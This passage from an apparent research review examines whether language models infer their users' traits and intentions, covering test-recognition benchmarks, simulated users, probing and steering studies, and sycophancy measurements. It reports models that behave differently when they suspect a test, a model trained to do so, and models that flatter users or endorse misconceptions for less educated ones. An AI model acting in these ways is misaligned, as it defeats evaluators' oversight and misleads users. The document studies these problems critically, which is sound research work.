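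The most direct way to measure whether models notice a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a finished transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The model's AUROC is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

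Part of that score depends on the assistant's replies rather than on the user. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model writing the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations. All the models they compared rated transcripts with Claude's replies as more like real use than transcripts with GPT's or Gemini's. The wording of the questions also matters. A fixed set that suited one model lowered another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best questions for each model.

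Li and colleagues say that they measure whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it tends to consider the possibility unasked. To study that tendency, researchers read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they reply. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% that Anthropic reported over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they are not comparable.

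A rise like this could mean that the model got better at recognising tests, became readier to write down its suspicions, or became more suspicious in general. A model that said it suspected a test in every conversation would get the highest possible rate on tests, so the rate shows that a model can tell tests from real conversations only if it rarely voices the suspicion with real users. The rate also depends on which remarks are counted. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a high score to phrases such as "they're testing how I respond", but it also counts remarks about a sandbox or a simulated environment, which are guesses about the model's surroundings that it could make without any view of what the user wants.

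Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. Another cited study found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. The paper also describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its activations, it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This experiment shows that recognising a test can change behaviour, but the researchers had trained the model to respond that way.

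Some evaluators won't assume that the effect is small. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the tests were unreliable.

### Layout or purpose

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations by training a linear probe to separate exam questions from chat messages. Such probes are very accurate, but exam questions and chat messages differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of layout and purpose in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Devbunova first trained a probe on standard benchmark questions and real users' messages of matching length. A second model then rewrote the users' messages as multiple-choice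 questions or structured word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled almost none as tests when the rewriting only made the tone formal and academic. It also missed every item in a set of test questions written like conversation, so it had apparently learned to detect the format of exam questions.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of text, so that layout no longer indicated whether a text was a test. The new probe labelled 7.2% of the rewritten messages and all the conversational test items as tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal about context, which may be too generous. The conversational test items came from one dialogue dataset and the real users' messages from another, and the probe trained on samples of both. It could have learned to distinguish the datasets without detecting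 whether a text was a test. It could also have separated the benchmark-style texts by signs of rewriting, because a model had rewritten all the ones that came from real users. Devbunova accepts that some of the datasets are only stand-ins.

Kwon's birdhouse messages avoided this problem because both messages in each pair came from the same source. A comparable study of testing would need pairs of messages matched on subject, layout and type of writer, with one written to get help and the other to see what the model would do.

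Even clear evidence that models recognise tests would be weak evidence that they infer users' intentions. Benchmark questions are undisguised, and models have probably seen thousands like them. Deliberate behaviour of the kind in the opening example is harder to detect because the user wants it to look ordinary. A teacher who plants a false date in an essay to see whether the chatbot corrects it will write the rest of the essay normally.

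### When another model plays the user

Many experiments replace the human with a scripted user, usually a chat model that researchers have told to play the part. Naous and colleagues tested how convincing these are. They took the opening messages of simulated users and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, which scores how likely a person is to have written them. Real users' messages averaged 90%. Messages from four chat models playing users, including GPT-4o, averaged between 0 and 3%, even though the prompts told them to be brief, to spread their request over several messages and to make the occasional typo. Models trained to play users scored 78 to 80%. One of these was UserLM-8b, which had learned from 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. (Naous and colleagues note that detectors focus on the prose of assistants, so a model that writes like a user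 may partly escape detection by being unfamiliar.)

Chat models playing users also behaved unlike people. They rarely ended a conversation, and they gave in more easily when the assistant suggested doing something else. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

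The choice of model to play the user affects what experimenters conclude about the assistant. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. That seems likely, but they did not run the same tasks with people, and UserLM-8b often added demands that were not part of the task, which may have made the tasks harder than they would be with a real user.

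The main worry in an experiment on user models is that the chatbot under study might notice that its users are simulated. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written documents, as many as a recent version of Pangram did, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. This result may not carry over to brief chat messages, because the documents averaged 751 words, short texts are harder to classify, and the researchers had asked the model who wrote them. But Pangram needed only 50 to 200 tokens to detect the simulated users. If a current model can do the same, a study meant to measure how it treats a struggling beginner may instead measure how it treats another chatbot, or how it behaves when it suspects a test.

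A model's suspicion that the user is a program distorts some comparisons more than others. Witten used the same script after both greetings, so any suspicion should have been about equal. His ten-point difference therefore still holds, though real people might produce a larger or smaller one. The distortion is worse when one group is more obviously artificial than the other. Suppose a researcher takes the messages of honest beginners from logs of real conversations and has a chat model write the messages of users who are only pretending to be beginners. An assistant that treated the two groups differently might have detected only the machine-written prose. Having one model paraphrase both sets of messages would help, but it would make both less natural.

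### Recognising a pretence

In one early case, testers hid an irrelevant sentence in a long body of text and asked Claude 3 Opus to retrieve it. Li and colleagues quote the model's comment that someone might have "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Nobody had asked the model about the testers' motives, so this is closer to spontaneous inference about purpose than anything the benchmarks measure. But it is a single remark about a conspicuously out-of-place sentence, and the model did not choose between its two explanations. A carefully planted error would look like an honest mistake, so a model would have to notice more than that it was out of place to recognise it as deliberate.

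Feigned ignorance is hard to study with simulated users because the model playing the user has to know the answer and hold it back. In Naous and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-4o mostly gave an answer as soon as the assistant asked. A sounder design would have teachers write questions as a struggling student would, on the same topics and at the same length as questions from real students, and test whether a model can tell the two apart. A simple word-counting program should attempt the same task, because teachers who imitate beginners may overdo the spelling mistakes, and a model could identify them from that alone.

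## User information inside the network

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for a representation of the user in its activations as it processes a message. Most of this work has focused on traits such as age and gender.

### Probes and steering

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations reveal the user's gender. They collect a few thousand conversations in which they know the answer and run each one through the model. At one layer of the network, they record the activations at a chosen token, often the last. Each conversation then has a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The researchers fit a logistic classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

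P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w·h* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. Researchers fit the weights on perhaps 80% of the conversations and measure accuracy on the rest, because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. They usually repeat this at every layer and keep the classifier that is most accurate on a further set of conversations.

The weights also define a direction. Moving the activations along it raises the classifier's estimate that the user is female. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations while the model writes its reply:

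h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses its direction. The prompt stays the same, so any systematic change in the reply comes from the edit.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat-13B, and a lot of later work builds on theirs. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on the resulting conversations. Their *reading probes* used the activations after a prompt asking the model about the user, and were 94 to 98% accurate. Their *control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's own message, and were 91 to 96% accurate. The control probes are better evidence about ordinary chats, because nobody had yet asked the model about the user. Chen and colleagues used the control probes to steer the model, and built a dashboard that displayed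 its four estimates and let people change them. A user could correct the model's estimate of their education, for example, and see whether its answers changed.

### Counting words does as well

The role-played users' wording may have given them away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training simple classifiers on the same conversations without a language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters.

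| Attribute | Chance | Reading probe | Control probe | Word and character counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The reading probes were no more accurate than the counting classifier, given the margin of error, and every control probe scored slightly lower. The classifier reached 0.91 to 0.98 accuracy using only counts from the user's messages, so the cues were in what the role-played users wrote. Some of those cues were specific to the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's users and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

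To put probe scores on a common scale, Garg defines a *floor*, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a *ceiling*, which is the most that anything could predict from the whole input. The *headroom* is the gap between them. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe matched the simple features, 1 means it did as well as possible, and a negative score means it did worse than the simple features. The best possible accuracy for these conversations is unknown, so Garg sets it to 100%. The reading probes score 0.27 for gender, 0.14 for socioeconomic status, 0.11 for age and −0.24 for education. The control probes score between −0.09 and −1.17. These differences look large only because the simple features are already close to perfect accuracy. For age, the gap is about two percentage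 points, so one percentage point of accuracy moves the score by 0.5. Garg therefore puts more weight on the direct comparison of accuracies.

Some well-known probes pass the same test. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. When tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the probes were 97% accurate, while a word-counting classifier trained and tested on the same data performed at chance.

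The published accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama-2-Chat models its user. Garg adds that they can't rule it out either, because the role-played users wrote in ways meant to reveal the trait, which meant a probe could add almost nothing to what the text already showed. A fair test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer, and Kwon's birdhouse messages came close.

A linear probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden coordinates through networks with random weights, and a linear probe recovered them almost perfectly once the networks were about 100 units wide. The coordinates accounted for only about 20% of the variation in a wide random network's activations, compared with 99% in a network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to output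 them. The paper mainly studies vision models, but its result shows why probing studies should also test an untrained network, as Karvonen did with his chess-playing models.

#### Does the steering evidence survive?

Steering tests whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, because researchers edit only the activations and leave the text unchanged. Garg's method does not test this. The objection about wording therefore doesn't invalidate a steering result, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

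If the role-played teenagers mostly wrote about school, the probe for youth might have found a direction for school as a topic. Adding that direction to the model's activations would make the model talk about exams, which a researcher could mistake for adapting to a teenager. A question about sleep would be a better test, because teenagers need eight to ten hours and adults need seven or more. If the model's estimate of the user's age had really changed, its recommendation should change too, whether or not it mentioned school.

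Researchers also need to test a random edit of the same size, since a large enough change to the activations in any direction will alter the reply, and to check whether steering one trait changes others.

### Reading the model's estimate instead of the truth

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on the traits assigned to the role-played users. But if a model mistakes a woman for a man, its reply depends on that mistake, while a probe trained on the assigned traits learns to classify her as a woman. Two later projects instead trained probes on the model's own estimate of the user.

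#### Transluce's decoders

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) infer a model's estimate of a user trait from its behaviour. They append a question whose answer depends on the trait and have another model judge what the answer implies about the user. If a model is asked where to renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it has apparently inferred that the user is in Japan. They call an estimate identified this way a *revealed belief*.

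They then trained a *decoder*, a copy of the language model under study that takes the original's activations and a question such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" and answers in words. In each synthetic training example, a system prompt revealed something about the user, such as how often they exercise, and the user then asked a question where this mattered. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the answer directly from the system prompt.

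Choi and colleagues tested the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B on real conversations whose participants had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder matched the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the survey answers. The decoder for the 70B model matched the survey only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing between male and female. Asking the 70B model directly did worse, matching the survey 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice one.

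The revealed belief depends heavily on the follow-up question. When Choi and colleagues asked for a third-person story about the user, the character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary, and only for gender in the 8B model. So it is unclear to what extent the network infers a real user's traits before a question requires them.

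The steering tests also showed that a decoder may accurately read information that has little influence on the model. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the decoder reported a different gender. When the decoder read a single middle layer, its answer changed but the subject model's behaviour did not. When it read every layer, the model's behaviour also changed, though more slowly than the decoder's answer.

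All of these are open models well behind the current ones, and outsiders can't probe a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 5. Transluce has instead studied how closed models behave. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, report that when models recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, they can express less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects vary between models and between researchers. These results show that models adapt to an inferred user, but they don't establish what the network represents.

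#### Belief self-distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a compact representation of the user that they could both read and edit. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using 13 attributes that included gender, income, emotional state and whether the user is benign or adversarial.

For each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave to each answer, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options. They then ran two frozen copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, read the conversation. The other, the student, saw only a question about the user. A small trainable map compressed 4,096 activations from the teacher into a *user vector* of 128 numbers, and another map added this vector to the student's activations. Training adjusted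 only the two maps, until the student answered as the model did after reading the whole conversation. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ b log₂(b / b̂)

where *b* is the probability the full model gives an answer and *b̂* is the student's. If the full model gives 80% to "male" and 20% to "female" while the student gives 50% to each, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. It is zero when they agree.

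Probes on the user vector predicted the model's answers almost as well as probes on the full activations, with a gap of at most 4% in macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts rare values of a trait as heavily as common ones. The user vector was much better for steering, which Holmov and colleagues measured by pushing the model from one value of a trait towards another and counting how often its multiple-choice answers changed.

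| Edit to Llama-3.1-8B | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Along the trait's direction in the user vector | 78% |
| Along the trait's direction in the full activations | 21% |
| In a random direction of the same size | 13% |

Steering through the user vector also beat steering the full activations in the other two models, by 23 points in OLMo and 13 in Qwen. Even a random edit changed 27% of Qwen's answers. As a further control, Holmov and colleagues kept the steering direction but replaced the learned map into the student with a random one. The learned map worked better in 85 of 86 comparisons for Llama, 62 for Qwen and 71 for OLMo.

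These controls show that the edits do more than disturb the network, but not that each trait has a separate representation. Steering one trait in Llama also changed the answers about the other twelve traits 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a model steered to see the user as a schoolchild should also revise its estimate of their income. The remaining changes suggest that the directions for different traits overlap.

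The main test counts changes in the model's answers to questions about the user, which does not show whether its ordinary behaviour changes too. Holmov and colleagues give examples of changes in open-ended replies, such as a cheaper travel recommendation after they lowered the user's inferred income, and they found that changing the inferred intent changed how often Llama refused requests. For most of the 13 attributes, though, the evidence concerns answers to direct questions. The user vector might be a short summary of the conversation, from which the student works out the user's gender only when asked.

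The most useful result from Holmov and colleagues may come from probes they trained on prompts that opened with an explicit cue to the user's trait. These probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the project's main collection of conversations, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for probes trained on that collection. Part of this difference may arise because the labels for the main collection were the model's own answers. Still, probes trained to detect a stated trait are evidently unreliable for detecting what the model infers when nobody states it.

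### A network that plays like a beginner

Jiao and colleagues found that the chess network Maia-2 still holds the information for good moves when it is set to a low rating. This raises the question of whether the network computes the strong move and then suppresses it.

Maia-2 turns each rating band into a learned vector, which changes how both of its main processing blocks attend to the board. The final layer, which turns the result into a move, does not receive the rating directly. Jiao and colleagues found that a probe trained to detect a threat at one rating also worked at the others, so the network encodes such threats in much the same way whether it is imitating a novice or an expert. At ratings where Maia-2 chose the wrong move, that move failed to deal with the threat or other deciding feature of the position 93.7% of the time.

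A replacement final layer trained only on the network's states at the highest rating chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest rating, compared with 14.4% for the original layer. Jiao and colleagues also amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the network's weights. This raised the rate of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

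These results are consistent with a network that represents the threat but gives it too little weight. They don't show that the network had selected the strong move and then suppressed it. If the activations already contained a finished strong move, a single new final layer should have recovered it in any position. But Jiao and colleagues had to train a separate layer for each concept, and outside the lowest rating band, a layer trained on one concept did worse than the original layer on positions that depended on a different one. They also note that retraining the last layer shows what can be recovered, not where the network's adjustment happens, and that the results don't imply deliberate concealment.

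Maia-2's task also differs from a chatbot's. It predicts what a weak player would do, while a chatbot playing against a weak user has to decide how to treat that user. Jiao and colleagues draw a similar contrast in education. A simulated student should lack the knowledge the real student lacks, but a tutor should keep its own knowledge and change only the explanation. A chatbot that confused the two tasks would start playing like its user, when it could instead find the winning move and still choose a gentler one.

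Maia-2 takes the opponent's rating as well as the mover's, so it could provide limited evidence of how players treat opponents of different strength. Jiao and colleagues always set the two ratings equal. Keeping the mover's rating high and lowering only the opponent's would show whether the network predicts softer moves from strong players who face beginners. The result would reflect how people on a chess site treat weak opponents, and a chatbot might have learned such behaviour from similar records.

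### Probing for what the user wants

A few studies do probe for intent. Kwon's study probed for whether a sender wanted appreciation or criticism, and it controlled for wording better than most. In a larger study, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score each user message from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user was seeking validation, emotional support, information or objectivity. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models reading the message.

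The probes for the 70B model separated high scores from low ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85. Cheng and colleagues computed this within each of their six collections of messages, so differences between the collections couldn't raise it. Probes trained on a single collection of personal-advice questions did only slightly worse on the others.

They also appended instructions to 300 messages, such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or its opposite, and nearly all the probes responded in the expected direction. However, a probe that only detected the words "emotional support" might respond the same way, which weakens this evidence.

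The labels weaken the case too. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied many of the scores, so some probes used Llama's activations to predict the score Gemini gave a message. They could do this if both models draw on the same features of the text, so their success doesn't show that Llama had assessed the message in the same way. The scores were also an unreliable guide to what people wanted. When annotators labelled 90 messages on the same dimensions, the largest models' scores agreed with them at an AUROC of only about 0.72.

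The steering results are stronger. Pushing the activations towards "seeking validation" and related dimensions generally made replies more validating, and pushing towards "seeking information" or "seeking practical help" made them less so. The edits barely affected the overall quality of the replies, as scored by a separate model. Unexpectedly, pushing towards "seeking objectivity" made replies vaguer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, that direction may control the tone of the reply rather than represent what the user wants. They acknowledge that the directions may capture wording that tends to accompany an intent.

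Holmov and colleagues include intent among their 13 attributes, but the network seems to represent it only coarsely. The direction from adversarial to benign was almost the same as the directions from sceptical to trusting, from hostile to conversational, and from low to high tolerance of AI errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). They interpret this as a single axis on which the model places its users. The training data may have contributed to this similarity, because about 27,000 of the conversations were ordinary chats and 31,000 were adversarial prompts. A direction that only separated these two groups could look like all four attributes.

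None of these studies tests whether a model can tell when a user is pretending. In the work by Holmov and colleagues, the label for each conversation is the model's own answer, so a user who fooled the model would be labelled benign, and a probe that predicted "benign" would be scored as correct. The average user vector is also classified as benign with 98% confidence, which suggests that a model treats users as benign by default until something in the conversation indicates otherwise. Losing a game on purpose gives little such indication, and "adversarial" would be the wrong description of that user anyway.

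The tic-tac-toe experiment proposed earlier could supply the missing test if researchers trained its probe on histories from honest beginners and from deliberate losers who never mention their intent. Histories in which users announce their intent would make poor training data, because the probe might only learn to detect the announcement.

A simple program given the number of missed wins and the quality of the openings would set the baseline. Garg did something similar for Othello, a game in which discs change colour during play. A program that used who had placed each disc but ignored the colour changes was right about 80% of squares, so a linear probe that was right about 74% did not show whether the network tracked those changes.

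If the tic-tac-toe probe beat its baseline, the researchers could steer the model along the probe's direction in a chat with an honest beginner. A model that had been leaving the row open to let the beginner win should then start to block it, while a random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

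## How agreement and quality change with the user

Researchers can also study a model through its answers alone, by sending it the same question many times and changing only who seems to be asking. If the answers change consistently, the cause may be the model's estimate of the user, or just a few words in the prompt that would have had the same effect if they had described someone else.

### The same question from a less educated user

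*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported early evidence that models endorse common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated, which is sandbagging in the older sense of the word.

The models may have guessed that the user believed the misconception and agreed to please them, which would require a user model. Or they may have continued a poorly informed text with poorly informed answers, much as Karvonen's chess network played badly when continuing badly played games. One way to tell whether a model is responding to the user or only to the wording is to apply the description to someone else. "I left school at 14. Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" would become "My neighbour left school at 14", followed by the same question. If the answers get worse in both cases, the wording alone is enough to cause the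 change. If they get worse only when the description is of the user, the model has at least kept track of who is asking.

It is unclear whether models from 2025 and 2026 still do this. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which sycophancy varied with the user's apparent demographics and was particularly high for Hispanic personas. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that users' gender and political views made no significant difference to how readily five models agreed with them. But all the participants were college students, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of education.

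Information about a user's ignorance can also improve the answer. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 machine-learning novices use a chatbot to debug two programs, each with four planted errors. One language model, which had the solutions, inferred the novice's misconceptions from their messages and passed them to GPT-4.1, which wrote the replies. GPT-4.1 tended to correct the misconceptions even when not instructed to. This explicit user model made the chatbot less sycophantic. However, an ordinary chatbot doesn't have the solutions, so it may not detect that the user is wrong.

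### Two weeks of one person's chats

Most studies of sycophancy use a single message from an invented user. Jain and colleagues instead collected real conversations from 38 students, who spent two weeks sending a study chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini and kept each student's exchanges in one long conversation. These conversations averaged 90 queries and 34,416 tokens. The researchers then compared replies to a new question with and without each conversation placed before it.

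The new questions came from ten posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In all ten, readers had blamed the person posting. ChatGPT rewrote the posts as situations that any student might face, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?". GPT-4o judged a reply sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

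The researchers also tried two other kinds of context. The *memory profile* was a language model's summary of the student, based on the conversation and similar to the notes that commercial chatbots keep. The *synthetic conversation* was the same length as the real one but was assembled from ChatGPT-written exchanges about facts and writing tasks, containing nothing about the student. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context, then the estimated change in percentage points.

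| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Student's own conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no rise reported | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the whole conversation it came from. Gemini went from siding with the user in 30% of replies to roughly 75%. Llama showed the opposite pattern, but it produced gibberish after 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones. The researchers excluded those cases, so Llama's figures cover only the contexts in which it gave coherent replies.

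The models may have agreed more because of an instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profile but not with the conversations. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They could test this by giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile, and the user's own profile with no instruction. If the stranger's profile raised agreement just as much, the model would be responding to the instruction to personalise.

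Two of their other results are also evidence against a user model. They asked Claude and GPT-4.1 mini to describe each student's personality and had the students rate the descriptions. The models did not agree more with the students they understood better. Synthetic conversations, which contained no user, also raised agreement almost as much as real ones in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini. For Gemini, anything the conversation revealed about the student could therefore account for about three of the 12 points. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes affect sycophancy more than its content does. That is plausible, but we can't tell from this study whether longer conversations would raise agreement more than short ones, because the synthetic conversations were as long as the real ones.

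#### Political explanations

The result was different when the researchers tested whether models slant information towards the user's opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini explained a policy on each of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale, without knowing which ones were written with their conversation.

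Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model could infer those views from the conversation. The researchers asked each model to guess the student's views, and the student scored the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.20 in how closely Claude's explanations matched the student's views, and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 mini. Students whose views Claude guessed very accurately therefore got explanations about 0.4 points closer to their views than students whose views it declined to guess.

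This effect looks more like the result of a user model than any other in the study, because a language model can't lean towards opinions it has no information about. But it is a correlation across 38 people. Students whose politics were easy to guess had presumably talked about politics, and a model may carry on with the vocabulary and emphasis of that discussion without forming any view of the person. A stricter test would have students discuss politics but quote someone they disagree with. A model that only picks up vocabulary would then lean towards the quoted person's opinions instead of the student's.

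In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation brought the models closer to users emotionally, but its effect on whether they kept their own judgement depended on the model's role.

### One conflict, two narrators

The forum posts that Jain and colleagues used are also the basis of ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark for *social sycophancy*, which means protecting users' self-image when they deserve criticism. Three of its four measures are *validation* (affirming the user's feelings or behaviour), *indirectness* (softening criticism or guidance) and *framing* (accepting the user's account of the situation without challenge). All three can be good manners, so the benchmark applies them to posts whose readers had blamed the writer.

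The fourth measure, *moral sycophancy*, uses the same conflict with a different user. In one pair of prompts, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out with her coworkers. A model that tells both that they weren't wrong has sided with whoever was asking.

This may not be adaptation to the user, because a model that told everybody they had done nothing wrong, whoever was asking, would also get the worst possible score. To rule that out, researchers could have an uninvolved neighbour tell both versions. If the model clears the mother when she asks but blames her when the neighbour describes the same evening, it favours the person it is talking to. Klem and Peters cite a related result, in which models agreed more with false claims that began "I believe" than with claims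 that began "They believe", though that could also be a reaction to the word "I".

#### The same words in the app

Klem and Peters ran ELEPHANT on four models in two ways. One was through the developer interface (API), which lets programmers send messages directly to a model. The other was through the consumer apps that most people use. They collected 57,000 replies, using 1,000 posts for the first three measures and 1,000 pairs for the fourth. These are the rates of sycophancy over all four measures:

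| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some gaps between the app and the developer interface were larger than the averages. In the app, Claude softened its criticism 31.2 percentage points more often, and ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 points more often. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of pairs through the developer interface but only 43.0% in the app.

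The model's estimate of the user is very unlikely to have caused the gap between the app and the developer interface, because the users' words were identical and every test in the app began in a fresh chat. A more likely cause is that companies add hidden instructions to their apps and may send messages to a different version of the model, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these mattered. They suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the same company built both the app and the developer interface.

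This limits what we can learn about ordinary use from most of the research. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which mainly used developer interfaces. Jain and colleagues also used these interfaces, and had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't offer their memory features there. The rates in their table may therefore be too low for app users, at least for personal advice.

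A fixed correction would be a mistake, though. In an earlier comparison of overt praise in 20-turn chats, GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the developer interface (average score 1.98) than in ChatGPT (1.66), while GPT-5 was about the same in both. Different tests of sycophancy can also rank models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

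Replies also vary by chance. Klem and Peters put each question to each app three times, and the three replies got the same label on the first three measures in only 75.8% of cases. If someone asks a chatbot the same thing in two tones and gets two different answers, the difference may be due only to chance.

### What people reward

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how people react to being flattered. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human readers thought the narrator was in the wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant an AI reply that either backed the narrator or didn't. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had adjusted to be either sycophantic or not.

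In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and said they were more likely to use it again. In the second experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot judged themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

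These participants said what they would do, but the researchers didn't observe whether they returned or apologised. The result still matters for anyone who trains a model on people's ratings. The sycophantic chatbot took everyone's side and got better ratings than the alternative. A model could therefore get better ratings from a fixed habit of agreeing, without tailoring its flattery to each user.

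Users don't always rate sycophantic chatbots higher. Bo and colleagues had 24 novices each use two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices improved the programs significantly only with the chatbot that corrected them. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The researchers had made the chatbots behave alike except when the novice was mistaken, so there was less to notice. People may also enjoy being told they were right more when the subject is a quarrel than when it is a data-processing error.

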